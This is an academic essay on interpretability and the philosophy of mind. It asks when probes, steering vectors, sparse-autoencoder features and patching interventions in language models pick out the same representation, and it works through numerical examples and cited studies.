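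It could mean that the directions are the same, which is easy to measure but not very important in itself. An engineer could swap the two numbers in every activation at this layer and adjust the neighbouring layers to match. The colour direction would change from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), but the network would give the same outputs. In a different layer or a different network, (0.8, 0.6) may have nothing to do with colour. Within one layer of one network, similar directions are reasonable evidence of similar effects, because the same later layers process both. But the 16-degree difference between the two directions could still matter if the network uses it for something else.

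It could also mean that the contents are the same. Suppose the network has another state, in a late layer, that makes the next word likely to name something red. This state and the one at "scarf" share a content, since both are in some sense about red, but they have quite different effects. Raising the score at "scarf" affects the answer to any later question about the scarf's colour, whereas raising the late state affects only the next word, even in a sentence about a car.

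Finally, it could mean that the states have the same response profile: the same stimuli produce them, and they have the same effects. This doesn't seem to guarantee the same content. If people on Putnam's planet, where the lakes contain XYZ, happened to write exactly the same texts as people on Earth and trained an identical network on them, the word "water" would have the same effects in both networks. Yet many philosophers would say that the state it produces represents water in the network on Earth and XYZ in the other.

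### When representations form a kind

The members of some classes of representations have little in common apart from their content. Smortchkova and Murez, in *Representational Kinds*, contrast one such class, people's representations of wombats, with people's representations of actions. Psychologists have learned a good deal about representations of actions that nobody could have inferred from their content alone. When a hand appears to jump from one side of a body to the other, people see it take a longer path that a real hand could follow rather than a shorter one through the body. People's short-term memory for actions has its own limit, separate from those for colours and shapes. Seeing an action also seems to use some of the same brain mechanisms as performing one.

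Wombat representations don't seem to share such further properties. Wombats matter less to most people, but that isn't the whole reason, since food matters to everyone and representations of food don't form a kind either. People recognise food by a mixture of general abilities involving texture, colour and smell. Smortchkova and Murez conclude that a representational kind needs shared properties at more than one of three levels of explanation: what the representations are for, what procedures use them, and what physical structures realise them. The properties needn't extend to all three levels, so different physical structures can realise the same kind.

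By this standard, "all states that represent red" is probably not a kind. "Colour representations in language models" might be one if, for example, many models arrange colours in a ring and use it in the same way to compare shades. Pierucci and colleagues mention a similar finding for weekdays and months, which models arrange in a ring that they use in calendar arithmetic.

Smortchkova and Murez also deny that representations form a kind merely because the same processes operate on them. If a network can compare any two states by the same procedure, those states aren't necessarily all of one kind. This need not be a problem for anyone who sorts states by their responses, because a causal profile includes far more than one shared process, and states that share a whole profile have a great deal in common.

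A harder question is which responses count as manifestations. Smortchkova and Murez imagine an artificial system that recognises actions by looking them up in a huge store of templates. They think cognitive scientists would not group its representations with ours, even though both represent actions. But a good enough look-up system would have the same profile as a person unless intermediate steps count as well as final answers. In their example, someone who multiplies by repeated addition takes about twice as long on 3 × 6 as on 3 × 3, although someone using another method could get the same answers without this delay. In networks, such differences should show up in later activations, which researchers can read directly. A theory of how a network works, as opposed to what it outputs, should therefore include later activations among the manifestations.

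### Conditions for representing something

The existing proposals closest to a dispositional account mostly address a different question, which is whether a given state represents a given property. Harding proposes three conditions, drawn from work that many philosophers of cognitive science already accept. A pattern of activations should carry information about the property, the system should use that information for its task, and the activations should be able to misrepresent the property.

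Harding tests the information condition with probes. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the scarves are red and half are blue, H(Z) is 1 bit. Training a probe means reducing its cross-entropy loss, a penalty that is high when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. On average this loss can't be less than the uncertainty that remains. So if a probe has an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the scarf's colour.

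To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers ablate that information, change information about other properties as little as they can, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If ablating information about singular and plural changes this to 50 per cent each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" and "were", still at 99 and 1 per cent, the researchers have disturbed something else.

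The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and researchers suspect it did so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. They change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, this supports their explanation.

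The second and third tests concern what would happen if someone changed an activation, so they are close to tests for dispositions and face the same difficulties. In the scarf example, later layers might also get the colour directly from the activation for "red". Ablating the colour at "scarf" might then change nothing, even though the state at "scarf" would be enough by itself to produce "tomato". Similarly, the vial with two poisons would still be lethal if one were removed.

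Yetman proposes four conditions for a state to count as a representation: it carries information about something, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it would still occur under small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen. Yetman lets readers choose their own theory of what "can exploit" means, so they could understand it in terms of dispositions.

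Yetman departs from Harding in two main ways. Harding's conditions apply relative to a task, whereas Yetman thinks a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two parts of the city. Yetman also drops the condition about misrepresentation. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works well for a driver who stays on the highways, so accuracy alone doesn't explain success. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the misrepresentation condition as redundant for its own purposes.

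Meeting such conditions doesn't settle whether two states are of the same kind, since the state at "scarf" and the late state might both meet them despite their different causal profiles.

### What researchers can identify

Researchers can also locate a state and find out what it does before they know what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this could happen often, because networks may make distinctions that people have no concept for. If a procedure reliably finds a state, and changing that state has stable effects, researchers have something definite to refer to. The effects could be strange, such as making it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a".

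This fits well with a dispositional account, which allows people to know a state's causal role without knowing its content. But Pierucci and colleagues write at one point that a representation exists only when there is evidence that it is a stable part of the model's computation. A dispositionalist should reject this claim as worded, since the network had its dispositions before anyone collected evidence. Pierucci and colleagues may only have worded it loosely, because they also look for states that several independent methods can find, which would make little sense if each method defined its own state.

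What researchers can identify also depends on their tools. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but anyone can easily do so with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, researchers can't tell from those texts which one a state tracks.

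So far a dispositionalist can agree. But Joshi and colleagues also adopt the psychologist James Gibson's notion of an affordance, a relation between an agent and its surroundings, such as a chair's being something a person can sit on. On their view, two representations that behave alike in every interaction available to the analyst are equivalent for the analyst's purposes. A dispositionalist would add that the magnetised filing would still be disposed to respond to a magnet if no magnets existed, and so already differs from the other filing. Two states of a network can likewise differ in how they would respond to an intervention nobody has invented yet. The practical difference is small as long as researchers remember that a new tool may separate states they had grouped together.

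### How much a result supports

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three questions, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: whether a state and an output occur together, whether changing the state changes the output on average, and whether changing it would have changed the output in a particular case. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, though they accept that some of this reflects the field's writing conventions.

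According to Joshi and colleagues, steering shows that researchers can control the output, but not that the network itself normally uses the direction they added. That direction may mix several concepts, or change the output by a route that ordinary inputs never take. The evidence would be stronger if the direction also worked on new kinds of text, changed only what it should, and combined in the right way with the network's other computations.

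Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, divide claims about a feature into six levels:

1. Some decoder can predict the feature better with the activation than without it.
2. A decoder of a stated type can recover the feature to a stated accuracy.
3. A method has recovered the feature's direction itself.
4. Replacing the activation with a version rebuilt from the features preserves the model's behaviour.
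5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. The explanation correctly predicts results that it was not designed to fit.

A claim can reach one level without reaching the others. The first two concern what researchers can read from the activation, and the fifth concerns its effects. The sixth is close to the requirement that a property shared by two tests should predict the results of new tests. But the levels measure how well a claim about a feature is supported, so they don't by themselves determine when two features are the same.

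Shi and colleagues also give an example that shows why a failed probe is weak evidence. In a version adapted to colour, suppose a network uses a single number, h, to store whether a sentence mentions anything red and whether it mentions music. It adds 1 for red and subtracts 1 for music, so h is 1 for red alone, −1 for music alone, and 0 for both or neither. If each topic independently occurs in 1 per cent of sentences, a probe that outputs "red" only when h is 1 makes a mistake about once in 10,000 sentences, when both topics occur. A linear probe, whose prediction must be a straight-line function of h, does much worse. It can account for only half of the variation in whether sentences mention red, because no straight line can stay near 0 when h is −1 and 0 and then rise to 1 when h is 1. Researchers who tried only linear probes might mistake this limitation of the probe for evidence that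 the network barely registers red.

### Do responses determine what a state represents?

The main objection to a dispositional account of representations is that responses determine what a state does but not what it represents. One version concerns mistakes. Suppose orange scarves also produce high scores. The state might represent red and misrepresent orange scarves, or it might represent red-or-orange and be correct about them. The network's dispositions are the same on both descriptions.

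Appealing to information doesn't solve this problem. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. In that sense, no state could carry the information that an orange scarf is red, and if representing were the same as carrying information, mistakes would be impossible. If information is understood more loosely, for example as correlation, a state can be high when the scarf isn't red, but the correlation doesn't determine whether that counts as a mistake.

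A common reply appeals to function, meaning purpose rather than causal role. A seized pump fails at its purpose. If the state's purpose is to carry information about red, a high score for an orange scarf might be a mistake in the same way.

On one version of this reply, functions come from history. If a certain kind of brain activity helped ancestral frogs survive by carrying information about flies, then that activity in frogs today has the function of carrying that information, and so represents flies. Training might similarly give functions to a network's internal states. But much training rewards predicting the next word, so a state's function might be to carry information about texts rather than scarves. Harding adds that many models go through several stages of training with different goals, and that people use them for tasks the models weren't trained on.

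*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that functions come from the purpose people give a system through how they design, deploy and use it. A part's function is whatever it does to help the system serve that purpose, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater. Their concrete lasted because minerals in it formed plate-like structures, which had the function of resisting fractures although no Roman knew about them. Similarly, if a shop uses the network to pick out red scarves, the colour state has the function of carrying information about red, and its high score for an orange scarf is a mistake.

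This explains how mistakes are possible, but it also makes content depend on things outside the network. Suppose another shop uses an identical copy to pick out scarves in warm colours. There, the same high score for an orange scarf is correct. The two copies have the same dispositions but represent different things. An engineer comparing them would probably prefer to say that they contain the same kind of state, which people use for different purposes.

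Another reply, known as conceptual role semantics, is that content comes from how a system uses a state. On this view, a state represents red partly because it leads to conclusions such as "coloured" and "not green". Harding reports that several researchers have proposed this for language models. If they are right, a state's response profile at least helps to determine its content. The profile might be enough when the state represents a property of the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. For a state to represent things in the world, Harding notes, its role has to extend beyond the model, or something else has to connect the state with what it refers to.

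One could extend the role by connecting the network to a camera. The bearer would then be the network together with the camera, and real scarves would be among the stimuli. This would help to show whether the state tracks colours or only colour words. But it wouldn't distinguish the network on Earth from the one on Putnam's planet, because each camera would respond the same way to either liquid. To say that one network represents water and the other XYZ, we have to mention which liquid is actually around each network, or was around the people who wrote the texts.

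So the objection succeeds against the claim that dispositions alone always determine content, but it is weaker against the claim that they determine which kind of vehicle is present. Smortchkova and Murez accept that history and surroundings may fix what a representation is about, but hold that representations can still form kinds through the other properties they share. Two teams who probe and steer the same network can therefore establish that they have found the same state while disagreeing about whether it represents the colour of scarves or only the use of the word "red".

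## What experiments show when different operations target one representation

Suppose two teams want to make a language model's replies more polite. One runs the model on polite and blunt prompts, and subtracts the average activation for the blunt prompts from the average for the polite ones. The other takes the same activations and finds their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Even if adding either team's vector makes the replies equally polite, that doesn't by itself show that both teams have found the model's representation of politeness.

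Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared these two methods halfway through the layers of two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They used 50 pairs of contrasting prompts for each of five traits, including politeness, formality and sentiment. The two vectors never pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32. Yet they seemed to have similar effects when other models scored the replies for each trait. The largest Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, was about 0.25, and Venkatesh and Kurapath treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

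### Similar scores and similar effects

Two very different vectors can have the same effect. Suppose an activation contains three numbers and the later layers use only the first two. Adding (4, 3, 10) then does the same as adding (4, 3, −10), although their cosine similarity is −0.6. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that if even one direction has no effect on the later layers, every steering vector has the same effect as infinitely many others, at least for changes small enough that the later layers respond in proportion. On a dispositional account, these vectors are different ways of producing one stimulus, just as stirring a powder into water and spraying it with a mist both bring it into contact with water. A low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that there are two kinds of representation.

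But the experiment doesn't establish that this is what happened, because two vectors that barely affect politeness will also give similar scores. Suppose unsteered replies score 0.50 on average, replies with the two vectors score 0.51 and 0.52, and the standard deviation is 0.1. The two vectors differ from each other by a d of only 0.1, but neither differs from no steering by a d of more than 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that steering reliably changes behaviour, but the effect sizes they report all compare one set of steered replies with another, so those figures don't show whether both vectors steer.

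Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured how far an added vector moves the scores that the model gives to possible next words. After adding the steering vector, they added a second vector of equal length at right angles to it. If this addition had no effect on the later layers' output, the scores would not have changed. In Qwen it moved them 85 to 105 per cent as far as the steering vector had, depending on the trait, and in Llama 54 to 84 per cent as far. They suggest that such additions push the scores in no consistent direction, so the trait hardly changes. If so, the two interventions differ in ways that the trait scores don't measure, and they don't share a whole response profile.

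Even the trait scores differed in a further test, where adding a vector at right angles changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by a d of about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable scoring, but more variable scores would normally lower d, because d is a difference divided by the scores' spread. They also estimate that about 94 per cent of the directions in Llama's activations make no difference to its output, but they base this on how activations vary across 200 prompts, not on how the later layers respond to changes. If each prompt supplied one activation, the activations could have varied along at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions anyway. These problems make the experiment less convincing than the theorem.

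Vectors can also have the same intended effect but different side effects. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) describes steering a network that generates pairs of particles called muons. Z bosons can decay into such pairs, which produces a peak in the distribution of the pairs' combined mass. The steering is meant to move this peak without disturbing the other pairs. Fisher's criterion, a standard way to choose a vector, keeps the responses of the other pairs from spreading out but lets them all shift together. The paper's recommended criterion limits both the spread and the shift. Someone who looked only at the peak could mistake operations with different effects for the same operation.

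### One concept in several formats

Trying the vectors in new settings is more informative. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied how models pick up a relation from examples in a prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small". They tested four models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, on seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and translation. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

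Opiełka and colleagues built two vectors for each relation from the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. For the function vector, they patched each head's output from an orderly prompt into one with scrambled examples, such as "house → cold", and chose the heads that did most to restore the right answer. For the concept vector, they chose the heads whose outputs were most similar across prompts with the same relation, regardless of format. In every model, the top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors had no heads in common.

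In one test, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with English-to-French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model gave a 49 per cent probability to the start of a French word and 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows which output's probability rose most when they added a vector for opposites, and by how many percentage points.

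| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", 31 | "sweet", 54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

The fragment "su" probably begins *sucré*, a French word for sweet, and the bracket is how answers began in the multiple-choice prompts. If Opiełka and colleagues had used only open-ended English, the function vector and the concept vector would have looked the same. They also differ when the prompt contains no examples of opposites, where a function vector can still start the task but a concept vector does very little. As with the colour score, a missing effect in one background wouldn't count against a representation of opposites, but a difference between two vectors' effects in the same background is evidence that they belong to different kinds.

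The function vectors are harder to classify. Vectors for the same relation in different formats were nearly at right angles and had different effects, so as states they seem to belong to different kinds. However, Opiełka and colleagues found the same heads even when they patched activations from one format into another. The heads might therefore have a single multi-track disposition, like charge, to produce whatever vector suits the relation and the format. There would then be one kind if the theory is about the heads, but several if it is about the vectors they produce.

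### Directions that read but do not steer

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for directions that represent six colours in three models that take images as well as text. They got one set of directions from probes. For another, they averaged the activations for each colour and subtracted the overall average. To turn red into blue, they measured how far an activation extended along the red direction, removed that component, and added the same amount along the blue direction. A trial succeeded if, for example, a model given a photograph of a red rose then described it as blue. They ran 300 such trials on 60 photographs, with these success rates:

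| Source of the directions | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Adjusted probes | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The adjusted probes keep only the main dimensions along which the probe directions differ from one another. This adjustment helped in all three models, so the original directions probably combined something useful for steering with much that wasn't.

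A probe can read colour perfectly with a direction that is useless for steering. Suppose, for example, that activations for red are (1 + n, n) and those for blue are (−1 + n, n), where n is noise that averages zero and never exceeds 0.4 in size. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). The average red activation minus the average blue one is (2, 0). Suppose also that the later layers add the two numbers, giving a positive total for red and a negative total for blue. Adding (2, 0) to a blue activation makes its total positive, while adding any multiple of (1, −1) leaves the total unchanged.

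In this example, the probe and the later layers respond to the same difference in colour. If steering with a probe's direction fails, the reason may simply be that the best direction for reading a state differs from the direction in which the state changes. The failure therefore doesn't show that probing and steering target different kinds of state.

The results don't isolate the effect of the method, because Savietto and colleagues trained the probes on images of several shapes and took the averages from images of a single shape. Averages also don't always work best. In a harder test, a model had to report a blue triangle instead of a red square and describe a third object as before. Averages succeeded in 78.1 per cent of trials with Qwen but only 35.9 per cent with InternVL, where adjusted probes reached 46.8 per cent. The original probes never exceeded 2 per cent.

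### Features that track something without controlling it

Probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found a great deal of information in networks' activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that researchers still need to be careful about what they infer from the presence of this information. The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders. Researchers train these small networks to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, without specifying what the features should be. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) points out that the encoder detects a feature, whereas the decoder generates the corresponding part of the activation. These two operations needn't use the same direction, even for a single feature.

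Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained very small language models on artificial languages. One language consisted of arithmetic formulas that put the operator first, such as "+ 3 5". After "+" the formula needs two more expressions, and after "3" it needs one. They found a feature that was active exactly when one more expression would complete the formula. They held it at its maximum, at zero, or at minus its maximum while the model continued a formula. If the model used this feature to decide when to stop, it should have stopped too early or too late. But in four examples that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, it always produced the right number. A feature for adjectives, in a model of simplified English, also had no visible effect on how many adjectives the model produced.

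The models must still keep track of how many expressions are missing, since more than 99 per cent of the formulas they generate are valid. The feature might be a by-product of that count with no influence, or it might have an influence that other parts of the activation mask. Holding one feature fixed at a time can't distinguish these possibilities. When Menon and colleagues changed the autoencoder's training to reward causal effects, they often found features that did influence the output.

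In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. They listed the words that each feature promotes most directly. A feature's input score is high if those words also activate it, and its output score is high if amplifying it makes one of them much more likely. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were higher in early layers and output scores in late ones. Choosing features by output score raised the average steering score on a standard benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of the larger model and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

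A feature with a low output score can still affect what a model writes. One feature in Arad and colleagues' study was active on the word "primary" and had an output score of almost zero. When they amplified it moderately, the model wrote about a teacher, and when they amplified it strongly, the model kept repeating "school". Both effects make sense if the feature represents the word "primary", since "school" often comes next. The score missed them because it measured the effect on "primary" itself. Arad and colleagues also computed output scores after a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,". A state that records a scarf's colour would probably score low there, because nothing in the prompt calls for a colour.

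Other comparisons give mixed results. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares coefficients used to choose features with the measured effects of steering. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and had the opposite sign in 21 to 50 per cent of cases. However, the steering was very weak, typically changing the probability of an answer by less than 0.1 per cent. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that the difference between the averages of two classes of activation steers better when the classes are better separated. This held for several families of models, but it is a correlation, and the paper leaves open whether the models use the separation. So information that is easy to read often comes with a direction that steers, but researchers have to check each case.

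### Interventions that open a new route

Even successful steering can mislead researchers. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways to change activations, including adding a difference of averages. All three pushed activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Patching can do this even when it combines values from two natural activations. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

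Grant and colleagues constructed a small circuit in which an intervention produces the expected output by a route that no natural input takes. Inputs of class A produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the circuit outputs "A" if any of them is active. Each class A activation turns on one of the first two units. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and is active only if the result is positive, which never happens with a natural activation. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the circuit outputs "A" as expected, but only the third unit is active.

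Such a change can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the circuit gives a third answer, "C", only when a number representing the context exceeds 1. After the same intervention, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see nothing wrong. Leaving the natural range can be harmless, since a change that has no effect on the later layers doesn't alter the output. Grant and colleagues stress that whether leaving the range matters depends on the claim being tested.

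*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that can arise even when every part of the activation looks ordinary. The paper studies a method that translates an activation into a new set of numbers, replaces one of them with the corresponding number from another input, and translates the result back. Researchers train the translation so that the replacement changes the output as their hypothesis predicts.

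Suppose the first number in an activation records whether the subject is a man (−1) or a woman (1), and no later layer uses it. The second number makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man" then gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), since both are singular. If we rewrite each pair as the first number and the second minus the first, the man becomes (−1, 0) and the woman becomes (1, −2). Putting the woman's first number into the man's pair gives (1, 0), which translates back to (1, 1), so the model produces a plural verb. The swap changed the verb only because the translation mixed the two numbers, so it doesn't show that the subject's gender controls the verb's number in the model.

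Sutter and colleagues found this in a real model, Pythia-1b. They trained a translation under which swapping the subject's gender made the model strongly favour plural verbs, although English grammar gives a model no reason to work this way. They got a similar result for a more plausible hypothesis about Llama 3.1 8B, that the model adds two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 does not. Swapping the supposed carry from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps often had the predicted effect.

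Further tests suggested that this carry feature was spurious too. When Sutter and colleagues changed activations within the two dimensions the method had found, the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For agreement in number between subjects and verbs, by contrast, one direction could do both. Removing the two carry dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs of dimensions caused no drop on average, so the carry dimensions may have played a small part. Sutter and colleagues note that the model could have compensated for the loss, and that it may still store the carry in a more complicated form.

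The risk grows with the flexibility of the translation. Sutter and others showed in 2025 that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions the method finds any feature in any model. A successful swap is then no evidence about the model, because the method would have succeeded whatever the model was doing, a fault it shares with "beaker-litmus power".

### Why these are not quite finks or mimics

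Grant and colleagues' circuit resembles the iron pot with a grenade attached, because the wrong process produces the expected response. The gender feature is more like the styrofoam-hater, who detects something about a dish and then breaks it himself. In the swapping experiment, one state in the network records gender and another controls the verb, but the researchers' procedure carries the signal between them.

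A mimic like the grenade is part of the pot's surroundings, so an experimenter can remove it and strike the pot in the same way. But in these experiments the mimic is part of the eliciting operation, so removing it means using a different operation. Philosophers also stipulate that the iron pot isn't fragile, whereas researchers don't know in advance whether a network stores a carry, so they can't recognise a mimic by noticing that the result is wrong.

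The comparison with finks is weaker, because an electro-fink changes the wire's disposition, while steering and patching leave the weights alone. If the bearer of the disposition is the network with its weights fixed, it has the same dispositions throughout the experiment. Grant and colleagues' circuit was always disposed to answer "A" when given (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), but this is not the disposition that explains its answers to ordinary inputs. One could keep the comparison by treating the activation as the bearer, since the intervention changes the activation, but an activation has effects only through the layers that process it.

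Masks fit networks better, because other parts can compensate for a change to one part and leave that part's disposition intact. The mask is then inside the network, and Handfield would say this is impossible if the network is the disposition's bearer. Researchers who study a single component can avoid this objection by treating the component as the bearer and the rest of the network as its surroundings.

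### Telling one kind from two

Suppose again that two vectors, P and Q, both seem to make replies more polite. Before comparing them, researchers should check that each changes politeness more than random vectors of the same length do. They should also derive both vectors from the same examples, which was not done for the colour directions, and check that the steered activations stay close to those that ordinary inputs produce. Grant and colleagues show that researchers can train an intervention to stay closer to the natural range without losing accuracy, though they warn that this doesn't rule out hidden routes.

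The following tests could then help to separate one kind of state from two:

| Test | Expected result for one kind | Evidence for two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Steer in new languages, formats and tasks | P and Q succeed and fail together | Only one works in some settings |
| Compare the later activations that P and Q produce | Similar changes, by the same route | Different changes behind similar replies |
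| Measure side effects | The same other features change | P and Q disturb different features |
| Undo the change that one vector makes in a later layer, while steering with the other | Each loses its effect when researchers undo the other's change | At least one keeps its effect |

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) offers two useful measures of side effects. Stability is how consistently an intervention pushes the output in one direction across contexts, and collateral spread is how many other features change and by how much. P and Q could have the same average effect on politeness and still differ on both measures.

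The undoing test matters most when one state causes another. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind concept vectors might detect a relation, while those behind function vectors carry out the task. If so, a concept vector should stop working when researchers hold the function heads' output fixed, but a function vector should still work when they hold the concept heads' output fixed. Opiełka and colleagues also suggest that the concept heads might only be a backup. In that case, each vector should keep its effect when researchers hold the other set of heads fixed.

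When removing a state has no effect, researchers can remove it together with another state that carries the same information. If the model fails only when both are gone, each was probably masking the loss of the other. But two states that can replace each other in one task may still differ in other tasks, so this result alone doesn't show that they are one kind.

Researchers who train a translation to find a feature also need a control for the translation. They can train an equally flexible one to find a connection that the model almost certainly lacks, such as one from a subject's gender to the verb's number. If the control translation works just as well, they need other evidence for the feature, such as correct predictions about tasks not used to train the original translation.
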